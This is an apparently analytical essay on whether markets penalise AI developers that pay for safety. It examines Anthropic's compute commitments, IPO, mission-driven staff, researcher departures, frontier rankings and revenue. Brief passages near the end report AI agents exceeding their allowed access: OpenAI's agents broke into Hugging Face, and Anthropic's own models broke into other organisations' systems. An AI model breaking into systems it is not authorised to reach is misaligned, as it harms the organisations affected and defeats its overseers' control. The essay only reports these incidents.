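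Suppose Anthropic left a fifth of its contracted computing idle for six weeks while it investigated a danger. Its contracted computing costs $70.7 billion a year, so it would pay about $1.6 billion for the idle machines. If safety researchers used those machines instead, their work would add almost nothing to the bill. This works best when demand is weak. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. In such a quarter, Anthropic can't use the machines that run safety tests to serve customers.

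The commitments also depend on growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Revenue would have to rise by more than a quarter from October's level just to match that. Anthropic could cover a shortfall from its reserves for a while, but in a long slowdown it would have to raise more money or renegotiate the deals.

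Anthropic's debt makes slow growth more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, describes a March 2026 agreement under which Anthropic may pay the chip company Broadcom for equipment with up to $42 billion in notes that can be converted into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost $1.68 billion a year. Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $100 of debt would buy shares worth about $118. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss the conditions, it would lose sales, owe more interest and might have to issue shares at a discount.

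### What a share price can still do

Shareholders who can't replace the founders can still sell their shares. If Anthropic's share price halves, the company has to issue twice as many new shares to raise the same money, and the shares it pays its staff lose half their value. Large reserves let the founders ignore the price for longer, but not forever if they have to keep buying computing power.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is the best evidence on how a stock market listing affects long-term research. It compares American companies that filed to go public and then listed with companies that filed but withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of listing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but shouldn't otherwise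 affect the quality of its research.

Going public cut citations to companies' later patents by about 40% but didn't reduce the number of patents. Some of the best inventors left, and the work of those who stayed was less original. But the companies hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside. The decline in citations was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers who were harder to remove felt less pressure to favour safe, quick projects.

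Anthropic's founders are much harder to remove than those executives were, so its exploratory safety research, such as interpretability, might suffer less. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The Class F share makes that promise easier to keep, but it can't stop researchers from leaving once they can sell their shares.

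NPR puts the staff's combined equity at about $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. If news of a delayed model lowered the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper, and each founder, with a stake worth more than $20 billion, would lose over $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal stake in the price. But a founder who expects those donations to do a lot of good may still be reluctant to shrink them. On the other hand, employees with $44 million can afford to resign if they think the company is releasing a dangerous model.

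## Do mission-driven employees offset the cost of safety?

Employees who believe in a company's mission can help fund it by accepting lower pay than a rival offers. Economists call this gap a *compensating wage differential*. People want more money for dull or dangerous work and will take less for work they value. If a researcher would join Careful for $900,000 a year when Quick offers her $1 million, Careful saves $100,000 a year that it can spend on safety.

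### How a shared mission can create a rent

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* shows how such savings could persist when employers compete for staff. In their model, an employer can't see how hard a worker tries, so it offers her a bonus if her project succeeds. If she shares the employer's mission, she also gets satisfaction from success, which motivates her just as a bonus would.

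Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful project is worth $6 million to either employer. Each $1 million a worker would gain from success makes success 10 percentage points more likely. Workers who share Careful's mission value success there at $2 million on top of any bonus, while Quick's workers care only about money.

| Job market | Employer | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's average gain |
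| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too few jobs | Quick | $3 million | 30% | $0.9 million |
| Too few jobs | Careful | $2 million | 40% | $1.6 million |
| Too few workers | Quick | $6 million | 60% | Nothing |
| Too few workers | Careful | $4 million | 60% | $1.2 million |

When workers are scarce, firms like Quick bid against one another until the bonus equals everything a project earns. Careful has to make its workers as well off as they would be at Quick, but the satisfaction they get from working at Careful is worth $2 million to them, so it pays them $4 million. Careful keeps a rent of $1.2 million, which it could spend on safety. If a second developer with the same mission bid for the same people, though, the workers could demand most of that money.

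Besley and Ghatak also find that an organisation is harder to change when its staff share its mission. They see this as a drawback because it can entrench old habits. For Careful it could be an advantage, because people who joined because of its precautions would resist dropping them. These staff could provide the continuity that Alchian's theory does not explain.

### What people give up for work they value

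Able workers tend to get both better pay and more appealing work, which hides any trade-off between the two. Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Offers that gave more freedom to do science came with lower pay, but this finding depended on the within-person comparison. Freedom to do science can also help a biologist's later career, so she may accept lower pay for reasons that have little to do with a mission.

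In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran experiments on people who thought they were applying for work. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, and told most of her 434 workers about the company's gifts to charity. She then asked all of them the lowest payment they would accept to interpret images for a minute. Workers who had read about the gifts asked for about 14 cents and the others for about 16, a 12% difference that was only marginally significant.

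The best workers, those with perfect approval ratings, reacted most to the message. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message reduced that premium by 6 cents. In a second experiment on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs, applicants who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less.

Survey answers suggested that workers on Mechanical Turk took the charity as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. Selfish workers would care about fair treatment too. Careful's reputation might therefore attract people with no interest in AI risk, but they would leave quickly if it stopped treating them well.

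Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. They randomly varied the wage and what they told more than 1,100 job seekers about the company's social aims. Mentioning those aims raised applications by about 24%, three quarters as much as raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour. They estimated that the workers attracted by these aims were also faster and more accurate, which cut the cost of each unit of output by roughly a quarter. A social programme costing $1 million a year would then pay for itself in a firm with 411 such workers.

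That estimate comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and short-term data entry is very different from AI research. Hedblom and colleagues also cite an experiment by List and Momeni in which news of an employer's good works led some employees to behave worse on the job.

For permanent jobs, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2022) matched Swedish pay records to employers and found that workers earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. In a later summary, Krueger and colleagues report that they also followed people who changed jobs, and that the gap was larger for white-collar staff and people with high cognitive skills. Shorter hours don't seem to explain the gap, since Clark (2023), in *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms*, notes that staff in the greener sectors worked longer, often 50 or 60 hours a week. But the workers weren't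 randomly assigned to their jobs, and greener sectors may have had smaller rents to share with staff.

### A wage saving in a business that mostly buys computing

A 10% discount is close to both the Swedish gap and Burbano's first result. Suppose Careful has revenue of $10 billion and a safety cost of $500 million. At Quick's pay rates, Careful's yearly costs would be $7.5 billion for computing, $1.5 billion for staff and $1 billion for everything else. If its employees accept 10% less, Careful saves $150 million, which is 1.5% of its costs and covers 30% of its safety cost. A consulting firm with the same total costs that spent 60% of them on staff would save $600 million from the same discount.

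The discount offsets even less of the safety cost for a developer whose revenue and computing bill grow faster than its staff. If safety cost Anthropic 5% of its annualised revenue of about $81 billion, that would be roughly $760,000 a year for each of its 5,300 employees.

However, a large computing budget makes a few researchers worth far more than their pay. Suppose a team of 50 can get 10% more out of Careful's $7.5 billion of computing. That is worth $750 million a year, or $15 million per person, and Quick would pay up to that much for each of them if it had a similar budget. If they work for Careful for $5 million each, Careful gains $500 million after paying them, which covers its whole safety cost. Their combined pay would be only a sixth of its wage bill.

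These 50 people would be giving up two thirds of what they could earn, which is much more than anyone gave up in the Swedish data. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker's satisfaction is worth a fixed sum, however much other employers offer. A researcher who would give up $100,000 a year for the mission would be giving up 10% of a $1 million offer but less than 1% of a $15 million one. She might give up more than $100,000 when the offer is $15 million if she has little use for another $10 million. We can only find out by seeing how people respond to such offers.

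### Refused offers and rising equity

Meta made offers of this kind in 2025, when it recruited from its rivals for a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers soon afterwards. Dario Amodei said that summer that many Anthropic employees had turned down Meta's offers and that the company would not raise individual salaries to match them.

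Altman and Amodei were both trying to keep their staff, so they had reason to play down Meta's success in recruiting them. To measure how much the mission was worth to employees, we would need to know how many got offers, on what terms, and what they stood to earn by staying.

Using public career profiles rather than the companies' own accounts, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that two-year retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta fits the idea that a safety mission keeps people, but DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary public company, did almost as well. Public profiles can also be out of date, and they don't show why people left.

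Money could explain much of Anthropic's employee retention. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth about 28 times as much at the end of its first day on Nasdaq. Even after its value later fell towards $1 trillion, a researcher who kept her shares instead of joining Meta may have made the better financial choice. Belief in either the mission or the share price could therefore explain why she stayed.

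Anthropic also rewards employees who care about more than their own wealth. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees can pledge shares to charity and that the company matches their pledges. The match makes shares worth more to employees who plan to donate them than to those who plan to keep the money. Anthropic can therefore attract committed people without raising everyone's pay, although the matching shares still cost it something.

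### When staff think the company has broken its promise

Besley and Ghatak warn that staff lose motivation when their employer drifts from the mission they joined for, and that outside funders can cause this drift by attaching conditions to their money. Clark reports that wages typically rose by about 6.5% in the year after a firm suffered an environmental, social or governance scandal.

A 6.5% rise in wages would add $88 million a year to Careful's wage bill of about $1.35 billion. Careful would save $500 million by dropping its precautions, so higher wages alone wouldn't stop it from doing so. Losing the 50 researchers would stop it, because Careful would also lose the $500 million it gains from them.

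Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

Coxon gave up real money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe than that of people who criticise a company after selling its shares. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would lead it to do. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure on it and that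 private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. So we can't infer how serious an employee thinks the risk is from whether he stays.

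The disagreement grew around Anthropic's listing in November. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. These five sources may not represent the workforce. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company has since hired thousands more people. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

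Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If that view spreads, Anthropic will find it harder to recruit the people who once valued its mission most. It could still fill the jobs, but with people who come for the pay, the shares or the interesting work.

### Do departures discipline a company or empty it of careful people?

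Coxon's resignation may have changed what Anthropic did. His post drew more than 115 million views, and four days later Amodei published an essay on pacing the frontier, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a response to the post. Amodei may already have been planning the essay, but Coxon probably made it harder to put off.

Resignations also change who remains to object to an unsafe release. Suppose 30 of Careful's 100 senior researchers would refuse to help release a model they thought was unsafe. If 10 of those 30 resign and Careful replaces them from a pool in which only one person in 10 would refuse, 21 of the 100 would now refuse. Managers will meet less resistance next time, unless they fear losing another 10. The threat of resigning can therefore restrain a company more than the resignation does, particularly when the researchers are hard to replace.

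OpenAI lost careful people this way. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts played a part. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in 2024 with similar complaints and joined Anthropic. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts this sorting. It gives the careful firm better staff but leaves fewer people to object at the other firm, which may be the one with the most dangerous AI model.

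Coxon left the industry, so no other developer gained him when he quit Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged people still at AI companies to "call for different conditions", such as agreements between rivals to slow down. Anthropic's employees can vote on only a few special matters, so their main leverage is the threat to leave together. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that this threat can be powerful, but they used it to bring back Sam Altman.

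## Can a careful developer survive and lose its influence?

Jacob Coxon probably had more influence on AI development in the weeks after he left the industry than in his years inside it. A company, by contrast, can stay in the industry and lose its influence. Careful could stay in business for decades, with loyal customers and all its precautions, while Quick builds the systems that matter most, leaving no careful developer at the frontier even though none had closed.

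### How a trader can lose his money and still move prices

Milton Friedman argued that traders with mistaken beliefs lose money and so can't affect prices for long. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) showed that a trader's survival and his effect on prices are separate questions.

The paper's simplest example has a share that pays a dividend between 0 and 1, more often near 1, and a bond that always pays 1. If all the investors are alike, the share costs half as much as the bond. If they are joined by a trader who is preoccupied with disaster, he buys the right to 99% of everything in the economy if the dividend is below 0.01, and to a tiny fixed amount otherwise. A dividend that low has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The trader needs only about 3% of all the wealth to buy these rights, by the paper's formulas, but the share loses half its value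 when he enters the market.

Little is available in a disaster and the trader claims nearly all of it, so the other investors would pay a great deal for slightly more. The bond promises a payment in a disaster and the share promises almost nothing, so the share becomes much cheaper relative to the bond.

Kogan and colleagues then follow a pessimist who starts with half the wealth and loses it because disasters are rarer than he thinks. In one 400-period example, he typically has about 1% left after 100 periods but keeps the share price down until around period 200.

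Traders can also survive without affecting prices, as Kogan and colleagues note in the 2006 version. In later work, they explain that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much his share of consumption varies, not on how large it is. Suppose a trader always gets 20% of whatever the economy produces. The others always get 80%, so their consumption rises and falls in the same proportion as it would without him, and prices don't change. Careful would be in a similar position if its 20% of the market consisted of customers Quick never wanted, because Quick would have no reason to behave differently.

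The comparison has limits. Everyone in a financial market faces the same prices, so one trader's bets affect all the others, but nothing forces Quick to respond to Careful's safety tests. Kogan and colleagues also find that poor forecasters eventually lose their effect on prices if output or people's aversion to risk is bounded. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) leaves out traders who learn from one another, partly because money can change hands in a financial market much faster than ideas spread. AI developers influence one another largely by copying, which these models don't describe.

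### Specialists at the edge of a market

In 1985, the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed *resource partitioning* to explain how small firms survive beside much larger ones. Suppose three general newspapers in a city aim at somewhat different readers and together cover almost everyone. If two close, the survivor moves towards the middle, where most readers are. That leaves people who want a foreign-language or neighbourhood paper without one, and a small specialist can survive by serving them. In records of American newspapers, Carroll found that as a few papers came to dominate a local market, general papers became more likely to fail and specialists less likely.

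An AI developer might find such a niche among hospitals, banks or ministries that need unusually well-tested models. These customers would pay for some of Careful's precautions, which would reduce its safety cost. But the niche protects Careful only because Quick doesn't want those customers, so Quick can also ignore how Careful treats them.

A specialist can gain influence if its niche grows. After a few national brewers had taken over most of the American beer market, small breweries multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s. The national brewers then brought out similar beers, such as Coors's Blue Moon. If enough customers asked for Careful's kind of testing, Quick might offer it too. Careful would then have changed its rival's conduct but lost some of the protection its niche provided.

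### Measures of influence that disagree

An AI developer can have influence because its models are the most capable, because many people use them, because rivals copy its practices, or because governments listen to it. It may have some of these kinds of influence but not others.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite its weak debut with customers.

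Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not have been copying Anthropic, because the British government was also pressing companies to publish such policies. The evaluators who later became METR, who had no model to sell, had also helped develop the idea.

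Political influence can also depend more on a developer's nationality than on its capability. The French developer Mistral was only months old in late 2023 when it lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy took up a similar position, although the final law kept some of the rules. Mistral could be heard without having the best model because it was one of Europe's few hopes of having a competitive one. Its case also shows that a small developer can use its influence to weaken safety rules.

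### Developers away from the frontier

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the clearest case of a developer that survives without selling anything. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation in July 2026. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites an estimate by The Economist that the company has raised $8 billion in all, $5 billion of it from Nvidia. That would pay for about six weeks of the computing that Anthropic has contracted for in the year to September 2027.

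By most measures, Safe Superintelligence has had little influence. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that the company gave no public demonstration in its first two years and that Nvidia invested only after getting rare access to its secret research. Customers can't use its models, and rivals can't copy safety methods they haven't seen. Its capability is unknown, since Epoch AI scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

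This should not be attributed to caution, because Safe Superintelligence chose not to sell products, which is a different decision from slowing down. The company says on its website that it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and that its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure.

Its funding isn't good evidence that investors will pay for safety either. According to Singh, 29 new research companies raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. The companies' aims vary, so investors seem willing to back famous researchers whether or not they promise safety. That patience may have limits, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August that some of Safe Superintelligence's investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards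 a product. One investor said the first model was days away, but Singh's late-October account mentions no release.

Some other developers are missing from the leading group more because they lacked capital than because they were careful. The German company Aleph Alpha promoted its models partly for their transparency and for European control of data. In 2024, it shifted from competing on large models to helping companies and governments use AI, and its founder said that having a European language model wasn't enough to make a business. It had raised far less than its American rivals. Mistral has also trailed the American leaders, though it didn't present itself as especially cautious.

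EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that became a nonprofit, stopped competing to build large models but kept some influence. In February 2022 it released a language model with 20 billion parameters, trained on donated computing, that was one of the largest anyone could then download. It later turned to studying how models work and how to test them. Developers around the world use its testing software, although few of their customers have heard of it.

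Other safety-minded organisations never joined the race. Singh mentions Conjecture, a start-up that has investigated systems with deliberately limited abilities, and RESI, a nonprofit working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Even if their methods worked, a frontier developer would still have to adopt them, or a government would have to require their use.

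None of these organisations clearly lost a place at the frontier because of its precautions. Most never had the money to hold one.

### What an absence from the lead costs

Even the best-funded developers are normally overtaken. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led it for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

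Those figures count models, not companies. The table shows which generally available model led on Epoch AI's scores from August 2025 to June 2026.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Days in front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 42 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 23 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 56 |
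| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 28 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 49 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | At least 47 |

The leading model changed six times in these months, but the leading company changed only twice, because OpenAI's new models mostly replaced its own earlier ones at the top. So a company that gives up first place can't assume it will regain it in seven weeks.

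Even so, a developer can catch up quickly. When GPT-5 came out, Google's best model was nearly four points behind it on the index. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of OpenAI's best. Despite its pauses in 2026, OpenAI was level with Anthropic by November.

The scores can also be used to estimate roughly how far a delay would set a developer back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February with a score of 155.6, only 0.3 points behind the best model available. If it had spent four more weeks on testing, the model would have come out on the same day as GPT-5.4 Pro and been 2.4 points behind. That is a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than Google overcame in three months.

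These gaps are uncertain. In June, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's error ranges for both run from about 158 to about 170, so nobody could be confident which was better. The index also leaves out models that developers haven't released. A company that delays releasing a finished model can keep training the next one, but one that stops training may fall further behind each month if AI research has increasing returns.

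Anthropic never led this table, yet its sales to businesses grew enormously in the same months. Apparently a developer can keep its customers without ranking first, as long as it stays close to the leader.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer has to build frontier models to make AI safer. New dangers appear first in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. Rivals are more likely to copy a company that competes with them, and governments are more likely to believe it when it says a precaution is practical. If the careful developer dropped out, less careful ones would take its customers and staff.

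The first reason has weakened. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. Independent researchers can therefore study the inner workings of models about as capable as the best closed ones were four months earlier. But they can't warn anyone about a danger that appears only in the newest models, and they have less computing power for large experiments.

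Some evidence suggests that leaders listen to one another. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, and in December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* noted that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this. By then OpenAI had also made its own proposal. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to commit to common limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

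Anthropic's example may have had little to do with Pachocki's proposal, which he made a week after California sued OpenAI over safety, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face. A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to support limits even if no rival has asked for them. The proposal also doesn't bind anyone yet.

### The objection that staying speeds the race

A careful developer at the frontier is also one more competitor, and in the race models an extra team usually makes disaster more likely. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether there was a disturbing pattern of engineers leaving one AI organisation to found another that claimed to be safer. Anthropic's founders had done the same three years before Sutskever, and OpenAI began partly out of worry about Google. Each new company has brought in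 more money and hired more researchers.

Coxon makes this objection to Anthropic. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he wants the company to refuse to build models that autonomously develop their successors, and that he thinks only political action will slow the industry down. Anthropic's amended prospectus supports part of his case. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, it warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

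It is harder to show that Anthropic has sped up the whole industry. Removing every Anthropic model from Epoch AI's scores would not change the list of leaders in the table, so Anthropic didn't directly raise the public frontier in those months. But OpenAI might have released its models later without a close rival, and we can't tell from the scores how fast it would have moved alone. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, which may be a coincidence or a sign that the companies time their releases to compete.

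The same calculation weakens the case for staying. If the capability frontier would have been about as high without Anthropic's models, then Anthropic's presence hasn't kept a careless company out of first place, and the case for staying has to rest on its effect on rivals and governments.

Careful might avoid some of the harm by deliberately staying a little behind. If it always released its models two months after Quick's, it would put less pressure on Quick to hurry, and it could still study nearly the most capable systems and sell to most customers. Quick might respond by testing more, or it might only make more money. But Careful couldn't stay much further behind without changing its business, because with a four-month lag its best model would be about as good as one that customers could download for free.

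## Does Anthropic's commercial success refute the selection argument?

Anthropic has stayed close to the frontier, and by 2026 it was selling more than OpenAI. This makes it the obvious counterexample to the claim that markets punish costly safety. Whether it refutes the claim depends on which version we test.

| Version | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful firms exit | A careful developer pays its bills from sales | It closes, or survives only because investors cover its losses |
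| Careful firms lose share | It gains share while keeping its precautions | It grows more slowly than rivals with equally good models |
| Careful firms become less careful | It grows and keeps precautions that rivals don't take | It drops precautions to keep up |

A single careful developer that survives disproves the claim that none can. Most people who make the argument claim only that careful developers tend not to survive, and one company's success is weak evidence against that. The company must also be making real sacrifices for safety. If it only talks about safety, its success doesn't test any of the three versions of the argument.

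### Revenue, losses and market share

The table uses figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) gives the quarterly growth rates.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on the previous year or quarter | Operating result |
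| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | About 840% | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | About 1,090% | −$8.06 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $94.3 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The notes became a larger liability on paper as Anthropic's value rose. The operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

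Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers. In 2025, two customers each provided 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, but the five largest together provided about a quarter.

At the start of 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $1 billion and OpenAI had $5.5 billion, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). By October 2026, Anthropic had about $81 billion and OpenAI had $50 billion. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI does not. Anthropic's partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO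 prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If OpenAI counted its partners' sales in full, its figure might be closer to $70 billion, and Anthropic's lead would be about 16% instead of 62%.

Anthropic leads in sales to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue in late 2025. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), so OpenAI remained far ahead with the public.

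In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic stopped gaining on OpenAI, whose revenue grew by nearly 50%. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and Anthropic's retention of data from users of its Fable model. If Anthropic keeps that data to detect misuse, any sales it lost as a result are a cost of safety. A software executive told ITPro that Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone that summer after it was ordered to block foreign nationals from using them. This may also have hurt sales.

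Anthropic blamed the quarter's operating loss on expensive short-term computing and $2 billion in non-cash charges from its donation programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that a temporary discount on computing from SpaceX may also have run out.

Anthropic's commercial record is evidence against the first two versions of the argument. Its sales nearly covered its operating costs in 2026, and the company took a large share of the market from a rival that started more than five times its size.

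### The listing and the first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

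The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price* reports that they fell to $81.91 on 24 November, below the offer price, and recovered to $106.45 by 30 November. That day Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. On 1 December the shares dropped about 3%, then traded 3% above the previous close.

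A 3% movement in the share price, in either direction, is weak evidence of whether investors mind paying for safety, because an investment bank recommended the shares on the same day and the price had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in less than two weeks. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) also thought that some buyers just didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

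### Did customers come for the safety?

Anthropic told investors that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". According to Wang and Soni, the company said in the same filing that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Both can be true, because customers may pay for reliability and security but not for protecting anyone else.

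Another of Anthropic's warnings to investors suggests that the market only partly rewards safety. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company said that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and hurt its own business. If customers could easily tell careful developers from careless ones, a rival's accident should instead bring Anthropic new business.

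In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's that quarter. Customers apparently cared more about how well the models worked than about the break-in. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic had to admit that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so customers had no alternative with a clean record. Customers may also take longer than a quarter to switch contracts.

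Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times as high. If the two figures are comparable, nearly 70% of revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. A reputation for safety could help win a first contract, but a customer that multiplies its spending by nine has probably found the product useful, and may also have trusted Claude with more sensitive work.

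Choices between equally capable models would be better evidence. If banks and hospitals paid more for Claude than for a rival that did their work just as well, or left Anthropic after a safety failure that hadn't affected their own work, safety would be the likely reason. Anthropic could also publish how often customers mention safety when they choose or reject Claude. But buyers have reason to give an answer that makes them look good, so what they pay would be more convincing.

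### Did safety research improve the product?

Some research that makes models safer also makes them more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a 2023 profile of Anthropic, says this method is used both to improve AI and to make it safer. If such research brings in enough sales to pay for itself, it isn't a safety cost.

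This could explain why Anthropic's safety work didn't slow it down. It explains less well why Anthropic grew faster than its rivals, because they use the same training method. Safety research could give Anthropic a lasting advantage only if the company learned something that rivals couldn't easily copy, or became better at applying what everyone knew.

Anthropic presumably continued its safety research while releasing both popular models and ones that customers disliked. So that research doesn't guarantee a good product, although the disliked models might have been worse without it.

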